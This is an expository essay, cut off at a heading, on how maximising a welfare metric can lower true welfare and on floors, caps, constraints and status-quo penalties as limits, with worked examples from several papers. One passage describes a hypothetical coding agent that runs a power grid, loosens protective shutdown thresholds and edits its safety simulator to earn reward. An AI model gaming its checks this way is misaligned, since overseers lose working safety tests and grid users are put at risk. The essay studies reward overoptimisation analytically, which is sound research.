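# Constraints, floors, targets and status-quo penalties as limits on maximising a welfare metric

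## How maximising a welfare metric can reduce welfare, and four ways to limit the push

A welfare metric is a number meant to measure how well a group of people are doing. It is usually a sum or an average over people, such as the average answer to a government's life satisfaction survey or a health service's total of years of healthy life. True welfare is how well those people are actually doing, and the metric measures it imperfectly. The metric is therefore a proxy, a measured quantity that somebody optimises in place of the thing that matters.

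Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, advise against maximising aggregate happiness. They observe that better measurement of individual welfare has revived economists' old hope of using aggregate happiness as a social welfare function, a formula that ranks whole states of society by a single figure. Designers of AI systems also have to decide whether to maximise a welfare metric, because many such systems learn by maximising a numerical reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, count an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. No welfare metric is perfect, so any system that maximises one is misaligned by that standard, and the practical question is how much damage the difference does.

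Maximising a welfare metric sometimes reduces welfare a lot. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it lower the thing it stands for. Designers have four main ways to limit overoptimisation: constrained reinforcement learning, welfare floors, satisficing targets, and penalties for departing from the status quo. Which of them helps depends on how the harm occurs.

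### Errors that selection favours

People usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by this name.

The mildest form is regressional. Suppose the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise. Picking the policy with the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a policy that scores 10 points above average on M is expected to be only 5 points above average on G. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. In this simple case, the chosen policy tends to achieve less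 than its score suggests, but maximising M does no harm because a higher M still goes with a higher expected G.

That comfort depends on how the error, meaning the metric minus the goal, is distributed. A heavy tail is a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise recent mathematical work that compares the tail of the error with the tail of the goal. Where the goal has the heavier tail, hard selection on the metric stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, the top scores first stop carrying any information about the goal and then begin to run against it, in some cases without limit. Mathematicians have proved these results only for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because that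 would require knowing the true goal, which seems right. They also treat the harmful regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along every dimension the metric leaves unconstrained. That reason is suggestive, but the conclusion is still a judgement, since not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no evidence that it is heavy.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the next mechanism extremal. People learn how the metric relates to the goal under ordinary conditions, and selecting for a high metric then moves the world to conditions where that relation no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. A survey question that tracks welfare well among people who answer between 4 and 8 out of 10 might barely track it in a population where everyone answers 10.

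In the causal variant, intervening breaks the link between the metric and the goal. The most direct form is metric manipulation, where someone changes the metric without affecting the goal, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. The adversarial variant involves other agents with their own aims. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

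Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, argue that nobody can trust a national happiness index once a government has made it an official goal, because citizens then have a reason to answer strategically and the government has a reason to manipulate the index in its own favour. This argument from incentives doesn't establish how large the distortion would be in a given country, but it does show that making a sound survey a target can be enough to make it unreliable.

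### Attributes that the metric omits

A metric measured without error can also do harm if it leaves out things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) models a world with L attributes that people value. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A designer gives a machine a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

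If this process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, and spending those resources on a covered attribute would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. The attributes can be the welfare of particular people as well as goods. If a metric leaves out children too young to survey, maximising it can reduce their welfare to free resources for the people it covers.

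Driving an attribute to its minimum need not be disastrous, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, for any level of utility, the set of states that are feasible with the available resources and reach at least that level must be compact. Here this means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, where how low depends on the chosen level of utility. Given both, maximising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below that level. The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient for the guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns in every attribute ensure the first condition holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms and no attribute becomes almost free.

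Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, for a true total of 18, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the machine raises the proxy, the true total may rise at first, and could reach its maximum of 20, with every attribute at 5. When the proxy reaches its own maximum, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy has then risen from 6 to 14.1, while the true total has fallen from 18 to 14.1.

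In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem predicts harm only if the minimum is low enough, which it may not be in a given case. In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, each with a minimum of zero, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. A machine that starts at (2,2), where utility is 4, and maximises x alone ends at a utility of about 4.25, which is an improvement. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things get.

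Neth offers two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best state, though it may still be better than doing nothing. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum in the status quo, and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the status quo. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than the status quo. If the same example starts at (3,3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

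Most of the conclusion comes from Actual Balance, which assumes that the state the proxy leads to is worse than the present. The theorem shows only that the proxy leads there. The assumption is still useful because it turns a question about topology into one that people can investigate case by case: does the metric omit something whose complete loss no gain elsewhere would make up for? Most welfare metrics probably do. Neth also concedes that the results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm arrives.

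Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies within their model. The first is for the machine to hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, so that each gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. They admit that leaving a large and unknown set of attributes alone is hard. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the updates. Neth objects that such updating requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, which people could not do when they settled for a proxy. Stopping when things get worse requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but delayed effects can hide even that.

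### Why a stronger optimiser needs a limit

How close a system gets to a bad outcome depends on how capable it is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare a fully capable maximiser of a fixed proxy with an uninformed policy, chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. They calculate how many bits of information about the true goal the proxy must carry for the maximiser to stay above a safety threshold. In complex environments the number is enormous, because the designer would need to specify acceptable outcomes for a vast range of contingencies. With less information, the maximiser falls below the threshold and the uninformed policy does better, because a system that acts at random seldom does anything terrible.

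The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar outcomes. Human preferences have far more structure than that. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption to allow clusters of similar outcomes and expect the number to stay very large, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

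Their other result matters more for designing safeguards. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy combined with some limited strength of optimisation beats the uninformed policy. They name this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a useful setting exists but gives no method for finding it when true welfare cannot be observed.

### Two people and four policies

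A small example with two people and four policies lets us compare safeguards on the same numbers. Policy A leaves things as they are. Policy B gives both people modest help. Policy C helps only the first person, partly at the second person's expense. Policy D coaches people to report satisfaction and funds the coaching by, say, cutting services that both people use.

| Policy | Measured welfare (first, second person) | Measured total | True welfare (first, second person) | True total |
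|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leave as is | 5, 5 | 10 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| B, modest help for both | 7, 6 | 13 | 7, 6 | 13 |
| C, help only the first | 13, 2 | 15 | 13, 2 | 15 |
| D, coach the answers | 9, 9 | 18 | 4, 4 | 8 |

A system that maximises the measured total picks D, which scores 18. The true total under D is 8, below the status quo total of 10. D is a self-defeating optimum, meaning a policy that scores best on the welfare metric but yields less true welfare than leaving things as they are. The survey is accurate for A, B and C but overstates D by ten points, which is why D scores highest. Neth measures the damage in two ways. The loss against the status quo is 10 − 8 = 2, and the loss against the best available true total is 15 − 8 = 7.

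Policy C raises a different worry. Its score is accurate and its true total is the highest of the four, but the second person drops from 5 to 2. Someone who cares only about totals will choose C, while someone who also cares about how welfare is distributed will probably prefer B. A safeguard may be meant to prevent outcomes like D, outcomes like C, or both, so its success at each aim should be judged separately.

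Real cases are harder than this example because a capable system may have billions of policies to choose from rather than four, and it never observes true welfare, which the example lists in a column.

### Four ways to limit the push

A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. It may involve chance, for instance by choosing one action nine times in ten and another otherwise. In the example, each policy is a single choice.

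In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds constraints, which are conditions the final policy must meet even if meeting them lowers the reward. A designer might ask for the highest average patient satisfaction, subject to an average wait of no more than four hours. The reward and the constraint are measured separately, so a high reward cannot make up for breaking the constraint. Neither one specifies how the system should treat things they don't measure.

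Algorithms often handle a constraint by rewriting the problem as an unconstrained one. The system then maximises the reward plus a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, times the margin by which it meets the constraint. Suppose ten hours of care are divided between two patients. An hour is worth 3 points to the first patient and 1 point to the second, and the second must get at least 4 points. The best division gives six hours to the first patient and four to the second, for a total of 22 points. Lowering the requirement to 3 points would raise the total to 24, so the multiplier is 2, the amount by which each required point reduces the total. If the second patient would get more than 4 points even without the requirement, the constraint would not bind and its multiplier would be zero.

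A welfare floor is a constraint that sets a minimum for each person's welfare, or for some other quantity. The system still maximises the total, but only over policies that keep everyone at or above the floor, so it cannot push one person below that level even when others would gain more than that person loses. Each person's constraint has its own multiplier, and a floor set too high may leave no policy that satisfies every constraint. In practice the floor applies to measured welfare, because the system can check only that.

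Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set level instead of seeking the best one. If a designer sets the level at 12, a policy that scores 12 is good enough and one that scores 18 is no better. A cap is a related device that sets a maximum for a measured score. Some caps give no credit for scores above the maximum, while others forbid them. The first kind removes the incentive to choose extreme options but still allows them. A satisficer therefore needs a second rule for choosing among the options that pass, and the outcome depends heavily on whether it takes the first one it finds, draws one at random or prefers the most ordinary.

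The last safeguard, status-quo regularisation, subtracts from the objective a penalty that grows with the distance from a reference policy or a baseline state. A reference policy is a trusted or existing way of acting, such as what human staff do now, while a baseline state is a condition of the world, such as how things would stand if the system had done nothing. In the version that Marklund and colleagues use, the system maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the distance from the reference policy. The value of λ sets how hard the system pushes on the proxy. When λ is near zero, the system copies the reference policy, and as λ grows, the penalty matters less.

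The distance between two policies can be measured with a divergence, a number for how far one probability distribution is from another. Two common choices are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence. KL takes the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each action, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. Chi-squared squares each change in probability, divides it by the old probability and adds up the results. If the reference policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new policy takes the first nine times in ten, KL is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms) and chi-squared is 0.64. Both are zero for identical policies and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. Chi-squared penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions more heavily than KL does.

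The four safeguards overlap. A floor is a constraint, and a penalty on distance from the status quo is closely related to a constraint on that distance, with the penalty's weight acting as the Lagrange multiplier. The safeguards differ in what a designer has to know beforehand. Constraints require knowing which other quantities matter, floors what minimum is decent, targets what score is enough, and status-quo penalties which existing behaviour deserves trust.

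### The test for a safeguard

After a safeguard rules out policy D, the system still maximises the same metric over the remaining policies, and the highest score among them may again come from an error in the measure or from something the measure omits. Relocation occurs when a safeguard rules out one self-defeating optimum and the system settles on another that the safeguard allows. Marklund and colleagues describe the same difficulty for repairs to a reward function. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator. A designer can usually forbid any one such trick after spotting it, but there are too many to list in advance.

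Every algorithm, theorem, experiment and government target should be judged by whether the safeguard avoided the self-defeating optimum or the system found another. A good score on the metric and proof that the system respected the constraint cannot settle this, because both are also present when the system has found another self-defeating optimum. Settling it requires some evidence about true welfare that the system was not optimising for, and a comparison with the status quo. The comparison also helps detect a safeguard that is too strict. If the safeguard makes the system always pick A, it will never produce a self-defeating optimum, but it will forgo the three points of true welfare that B offers over A.

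## Maximising total welfare subject to a floor for each person

A floor is the obvious answer to policy C, which raises the total by making the second person worse off. It is less obvious what a floor does about policy D, where the scores themselves are wrong. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how a floor changes what a maximising system chooses, and this result helps with both cases.

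### Welfare as preferences times impact

Their system repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two replies to a user or two patients who need a kidney. A list of numerical features describes each option, and each person has a weight for every feature. A person's utility from an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. Utility is linear in the features, but a designer can add squares or products of features to the list if people's preferences are more complicated.

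Suppose a clinic's scheduling system chooses between a fast plan and a slow plan. The fast plan is 2 units better on waiting times and 1 unit worse on appointment length. Ann's weights for these features are 1 and 0.5, so she prefers the fast plan by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Ben's weights are 0.5 and 2, so he prefers the slow plan by 2 − 1 = 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare against a system that tosses a coin, which would pick each plan half the time. A system that always picks the fast plan therefore gives Ann a welfare of 0.75 and Ben −0.5.

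The impact vector summarises the system's choices with one number for each feature. Each decision contributes the difference in features between its two options, multiplied by p − 0.5, where p is the probability that the system picks the first option. The impact vector is the average of these contributions over all the decisions the system will face. If the clinic's only decision is the one above and the system always picks the fast plan, the impact vector is (1, −0.5). Each person's welfare is the inner product of their weights and this vector, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This gives 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for Ann and 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 for Ben, as before.

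This makes the problem much easier, because welfare depends linearly on the impact vector but in a complicated way on the system's internal parameters. The set of achievable impacts is also convex, because a system can achieve any mixture of two achievable impacts by randomising between choices. Maximising a weighted total of people's welfare is then a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers can solve exactly.

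In the model, the system's parameters are a list of feature weights. Their proportions set the direction of optimisation, which is the option the system favours, and their overall size sets its strength, which is how consistently the system picks that option. To maximise the weighted total, a designer sets the parameters in proportion to the weighted average of everyone's preferences and makes them as large as possible, so that the system always picks the option the average favours. In the clinic, that is the fast plan, because Ann's 1.5 exceeds Ben's 1.

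### A floor works by adding weight

Wojtowicz and colleagues define harm-bounded alignment as maximising the weighted sum of everyone's welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor. Formally, it maximises the sum of w_n U_n over everyone, subject to U_n ≥ b_n for each person n, where U_n is the person's welfare, w_n is the weight the designer gives it and b_n is the floor.

To solve it, give each floor a Lagrange multiplier η_n, which is zero or positive, and add η_n (U_n − b_n) to the objective for each person. Collecting the terms in U_n gives

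sum of (w_n + η_n) U_n − sum of η_n b_n.

The system's choices don't affect the second sum, so maximising the whole expression is the same as maximising the first sum. If some policy meets every floor, the theory of linear programs guarantees that multipliers exist for which the best policy under the floors also maximises this expression, and that η_n is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor. A system with floors therefore behaves like an ordinary maximiser that gives person n's welfare weight w_n + η_n instead of w_n. The extra weight goes only to people whom the original objective would have left below their floors.

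In the earlier example of ten hours of care, both patients had starting weights of 1. The multiplier of 2 raises the second patient's weight to 3, so their 1 point an hour now counts as much as the first patient's 3. Every division of the hours therefore gives the same weighted total, and the second patient gets four hours because of the floor. The new weights describe how the floor changes the objective, but they don't always determine the policy on their own.

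The multiplier also measures how much total welfare falls for each point a floor is raised. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each further point reduces the total by at least as much as the last. They can calculate the multipliers directly, whereas a system that learns by trial and error has to adjust them during training.

The floor changed who got the care, but the system still handed out all ten hours. More generally, the system still always picks the option with the higher reweighted total, except when the totals are tied. A floor changes what the system optimises for, but usually not how hard it optimises. It therefore does little about the danger that errors in the metric get worse as the system optimises harder.

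The reweighted total is also built from the same measured preferences. If the designer leaves a feature off the list, it has no weight in anyone's measured utility, and reweighting those utilities can't change that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted attributes therefore applies to the reweighted total too.

The claim about strength has an exception when the clinic makes only one decision and both floors are zero. Favouring the fast plan then puts Ben below his floor, and favouring the slow plan puts Ann below hers. Ben's multiplier is 0.5, so his loss of 1 counts as 1.5 and exactly cancels Ann's gain. The system has to toss a coin and gives up the whole gain. The floor applies to Ben's average welfare over all decisions, so a system that makes many decisions can usually avoid this by compensating him elsewhere, but the floor doesn't protect him from losing badly in any particular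 one.

### Choosing the level

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four levels for the floor. The simplest is zero, which guarantees that nobody does worse than under coin tosses. At least one policy, tossing coins, always meets this floor. But existing arrangements are usually better than random, so a person can stay above zero and still lose a lot compared with the status quo.

Another option is to guarantee each person at least what they would get under a random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and makes the choice that person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under a random dictatorship. They offer no such proof for harm-bounded alignment, and there is reason to doubt that one exists, because a system that gives extra weight to people who would fall below their floors encourages people to exaggerate their losses.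 Frey and Gallus warn about this kind of strategic answering.

The floor can also depend on what each person stands to gain, for example by letting nobody lose more than 5 per cent of their largest possible gain. A single floor for everyone can work badly when researchers estimate utilities from choices, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, because the size of a person's estimated utilities partly reflects how consistently they choose. Somebody who answers erratically appears to have little at stake, so a common floor below zero might never protect them. A floor set as a share of each person's own largest gain doesn't have this problem.

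The highest possible floor is the max-min value, which is the highest level of welfare that the worst-off person has under any policy. With the floor at this level, the system considers only the policies that are best for the worst-off person and chooses the one with the highest total. Raising the floor from a very low level to the max-min value therefore moves the system gradually from maximising only the total to putting the worst-off person first.

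Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer constraint, which they call public spirit. It lets a person do worse than under a reference policy if society gains enough. A number between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the social gain in each person's constraint. At 0, nobody may do worse than under the reference policy, and at 1, only the social total matters.

### The four policies under a floor

Suppose the system must pick one of the four policies in the running example outright. A floor of 5 on measured scores excludes C, which gives the second person a score of 2. That leaves A, B and D, and the system picks D because its measured total is 18. D's true total is 8, so the result is the same as without a floor. The same floor on true welfare excludes C and D, since D gives each person a true welfare of only 4. The system then picks B, with a true total of 13.

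| Floor for each person | Policies that remain | Policy chosen | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | D | 8 |
| 5, on measured scores | A, B, D | D | 8 |
| 6, on measured scores | B, D | D | 8 |
| 9, on measured scores (the max-min value) | D | D | 8 |
| 5, on true welfare | A, B | B | 13 |
| 6, on true welfare (the max-min value) | B | B | 13 |

Raising the measured floor makes the problem worse. Coaching inflates both people's answers, so D has the highest measured score for the worst-off person as well as the highest measured total. A stricter floor therefore removes the accurately measured policies one by one until only D is left. The reweighting result also rules out fixing this with extra weight, because D beats B on both people's scores and so ranks above B under any weights that count each person positively.

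The floor works well if D isn't available. Without a floor, the system would pick C. A floor of 5 makes it pick B instead, which lowers the true total from 15 to 13 and raises the second person from 2 to 6. Reweighting gives the same result if the second person counts at least 1.5 times as much as the first. The public-spirit constraint, with A as the reference policy, would allow C if each person gave the average gain at least about 55 per cent of the weight. Lotteries would weaken the protection too. If D is still unavailable and the floor applies to expected welfare, the system's best choice is a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of B and a 25 per cent chance of C, and the second person would still get only 2 if C were drawn.

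In the example, a floor on measured scores prevents the unequal outcome but not the self-defeating one, because D wins with or without the floor. A floor on true welfare would prevent both, but a designer could at best try to learn such a floor from examples, and the learned floor would have its own errors.

### The test on fitted preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on Community Alignment, a dataset of over 200,000 judgements in which people from five countries compared replies from language models. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses. They described each reply by 15 features and estimated each annotator's weights from that person's choices. They then treated the comparisons as the decisions a system would face and calculated the best policy for each objective.

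Maximising the total left some annotators with negative welfare, meaning they did worse than under coin tosses. So did a random dictatorship and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on people's preferences. RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting language model has the same effect, on average, as answering each question the way a randomly drawn annotator would. Under all three methods, the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widened as choices became more consistent, so stronger optimisation makes outcomes more unequal in this model.

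With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor rose towards zero. Most of the drop came from a few annotators whose preferences conflicted so strongly with the rest that meeting their floors ruled out the policy with the highest total welfare. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. This could put pressure on a designer to leave such people out, even though the floor is meant to protect them.

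The finding that nobody fell below the floor is not independent evidence that the floor protected the annotators. The result was guaranteed because the optimiser enforced the floor using the same estimated preferences that the researchers then used to measure welfare. They didn't check it against new choices by the same annotators or any separate measure of how the annotators fared. The example illustrates the problem, since D also passes a floor when the same scores are used to enforce and check it.

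They did test the estimated preferences. They estimated each person's weights from four fifths of that person's choices and used them to predict the rest. They also recalculated everyone's welfare with a more flexible model that includes the square of each feature. They ran both tests on Community Alignment and three other datasets. In the kidney data, respondents choose which of two patients should receive a transplant. In the food rescue data, 19 people involved in a food charity choose who should receive donations. Moral Machine contains trolley problems, in which people decide which of two groups to save.

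| Dataset | Unseen choices predicted correctly | Correlation between individual welfare in the two models | Share of best total lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.94 | 15.7% |
| Food rescue | 79.5% | 0.95 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 0.91 | 41.8% |
| Community Alignment | 74.5% | 0.79 | 26.0% |

Guessing would predict half the choices correctly, so the estimates are informative for kidneys and only slightly so for Moral Machine. If the more flexible model is the right one, deploying a system built on the simpler model loses at most 4 per cent of total welfare. The estimates of each person's welfare differ more between the two models, especially on Community Alignment, and a floor depends on those estimates. The optimiser also holds the people who need protection exactly at their floors. If the errors in their estimated welfare are as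 likely to be too high as too low, about half of them are really below the floor. A designer could set the measured floor higher to allow for this, but that would reduce total welfare further.

The datasets also differ in how people disagree. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on which features count in an option's favour but disagree about how much they count. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, many people want opposite things, so protecting one person more often means giving others what they don't want. A floor is therefore likely to reduce total welfare more in these two datasets.

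Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply only to the approximation if the features leave out something people care about, or if training changes how the model represents its options. They also assume that the designer knows which decisions the system will face, which may not hold in practice. Whoever sets the floors gains a lot of power, and the paper treats who that should be as a governance question that it doesn't address.

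### Income floors that groups choose

One argument for floors is that people choose them. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested the philosopher John Rawls's prediction that people who didn't know their own place in society would agree to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi had asked a similar question earlier and concluded that such people would maximise the group's utility. Harsanyi's rule has no floor, while Rawls's sets the floor at the max-min value.

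The experimenters put groups in conditions close to those Rawls described, behind a veil of ignorance about their own positions, and asked them to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. The groups were able to agree, and the clear favourite was to maximise average income subject to a floor. They didn't choose Rawls's principle. Frohlich and colleagues had expected something like this, because they thought people would balance the position of the poorest against what everyone else could gain.

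Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991), in *Principles of Distributive Justice*, repeated the experiment with Polish students and compared them with the American ones. Most groups in both samples reached a consensus, and they again chose average income with a floor. Individual participants also ranked that principle highest on average and Rawls's lowest. The two countries had very different economic systems at the time, so the preference is probably not just American.

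Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argue in *Choosing Justice* that experiments can help with a question philosophers have debated for centuries, because one person reasoning alone can't reliably predict what a varied group would agree on after discussion. They also consider an objection to any principle that people choose behind a veil, which is that someone who accepts redistribution in the abstract may resent it after earning money and seeing the tax bill. Their later experiments therefore examine whether people who work under a principle continue to support it, and whether redistribution affects how much they produce.

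*The Deliberative Justice Project*, a later American study of similar design, describes such a session in detail. Ninety-four groups of five people read about four principles: maximising the lowest income, no redistribution, setting a floor, and limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Each participant took an 11-question quiz on the principles. The groups then talked for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. Some groups needed unanimity and others only a majority. Afterwards the participants corrected spelling mistakes for pay. The researchers converted each person's performance into a yearly salary and redistributed the group's income according to the principle it had chosen.

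The finding that groups prefer a floor gives little evidence of how high they would want a designer to set it. In 14 control sessions without discussion, the researchers on this project imposed a floor of $14,500 a year. A floor of a few hundred dollars would have made the rule nearly the same as Harsanyi's, while the highest floor the group's earnings could support would have brought it close to Rawls's.

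It is even weaker evidence about whether a floor holds up under optimisation. The experimenters know every participant's income exactly because they pay it, so the experiments don't test whether a floor protects anyone when the measurements are wrong. Nothing like policy D can arise, because nobody can raise a recorded income without actually paying more. The experiments also don't involve a powerful optimiser searching through millions of policies for one that meets the floor in an unexpected way. They are still good evidence that many people consider a floor fair, which supports using one against outcomes like C.

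### An income threshold inside a welfare index

A designer can also build an income floor into the welfare metric itself. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026), a preprint based on simulations, proposes an index that governments could use to regulate automation. The index multiplies three components: Agency, Wellbeing and Economic Stability. Its main variable is the number of hours in a 40-hour working week that automation takes over. Wellbeing rises with the share of freed hours that go to family and rest, a share that Kandasamy calls redistribution.

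The income safeguard is one factor within Agency. It equals the real wage divided by a living-wage threshold, capped at 1. Kandasamy sets the threshold at 0.85 of the wage before automation. The safeguard has no effect until the wage drops below the threshold. It then falls in proportion to the wage and lowers the index.

This design depends heavily on the threshold. With Kandasamy's standard parameters, automating the full 40 hours lowers the wage to about 43 per cent of its starting level. A threshold of 0.85 starts to lower the index after about 11 automated hours. A threshold of 0.6 does so only after about 28 hours, and a threshold of 0.4 never does, because the wage never falls that far. At 0.4, the income safeguard is still in the formula but doesn't protect incomes. Similarly, a floor has no effect if it is below every outcome the system would choose without it, since its multiplier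 is zero.

A well-chosen threshold can still fail, because a low factor lowers the score without ruling anything out. A rise in one component can compensate for a fall in another unless a component falls to zero, although Kandasamy argues that multiplying the components prevents this. If Agency falls to 0.7 and Wellbeing rises to 2.2, their product is 1.54, well above the 1 they would give at their starting values if everyone had work.

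Something like this happened in the simulation, where Kandasamy trained agents representing industry, government and the population by trial and error, with the index as their reward. In a setting modelled on the United States, they settled on 30 to 40 automated hours a week and an index of about 1.4 to 1.7. Agents programmed to follow the formula for the best level of automation reached only about 1.05 to 1.15. The trained agents scored higher by roughly doubling Wellbeing while Agency fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Kandasamy interprets the fall in Agency as wages dropping below the living-wage threshold, and concludes that regulators should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the index.

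The published formulas fit a different explanation better. Agency also falls as automation frees more hours, regardless of wages. At 30 to 40 automated hours, this effect alone lowers Agency to between 0.75 and 0.67, even at the highest level of redistribution the simulation allows. That is almost all of the reported fall, so wages can't have dropped far below the threshold, if at all, and the income safeguard probably had almost no effect.

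The proposed remedy probably wouldn't have changed the outcome either. For Wellbeing to reach 2.2 with 35 automated hours, about half of the freed hours must go to family and rest. That is more than the minimum of 0.42 that Kandasamy's analysis implies for this setting, so the trained agents' solution would have met it. Requiring more redistribution wouldn't raise wages, because redistribution doesn't appear in the wage formula. A constraint on the wage itself would protect incomes more directly. With the standard parameters, it would limit automation to about 11 hours. The simulation can't show whether workers would be better off with that limit, because its only measure of their welfare is the index the agents were trained to maximise.

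## Capping each reward where it stops being a good guide

In the running example, a floor fails to stop policy D because coaching makes everyone's measured score high. A cap limits high scores instead, because a measure often tracks the goal well up to some level and badly beyond it. If a designer can find that level for each reward, the system can raise the reward that far and stop.

### Training under constraints

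Researchers usually state such problems as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The constrained version adds further rewards, numbered 1 to N, and gives each a threshold θ_i. The system must

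maximise v_0 subject to v_i ≥ θ_i for each i,

where v_0 is the policy's value on the main reward and v_i is its value on reward i. Reversing the inequality turns a floor into a cap, and an equals sign turns it into an exact target.

As with floors, each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, μ_i, and the combined objective is

v_0 + sum of μ_i (v_i − θ_i).

Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the policy to increase the weighted mix of rewards, v_0 plus the sum of μ_i v_i. The second changes each multiplier μ_i in proportion to the shortfall, θ_i − v_i. A multiplier therefore rises while the policy violates its constraint and falls, though never below zero, while the policy satisfies it. For example, if the threshold is 4, the policy achieves 3 and the step size is 0.5, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.5, and the next policy update gives that reward more weight.

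The process can swing back and forth without settling. In the earlier example of ten hours of care, the right multiplier for the second patient's floor of 4 points was 2. With any lower multiplier, the best policy gives all ten hours to the first patient, so the second patient falls 4 points short and the multiplier rises. With any higher one, the second patient gets all ten hours, 6 points more than the floor requires, and the multiplier falls. These rises and falls balance if the first patient gets all ten hours in 60 per cent of rounds. The average is then the correct division, six hours for the first patient and four for the second, but no single round produces it. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this limitation. Even in well-behaved problems, the standard guarantee covers the average over training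 and not the final policy, which is the one people would use.

### Safe RLHF

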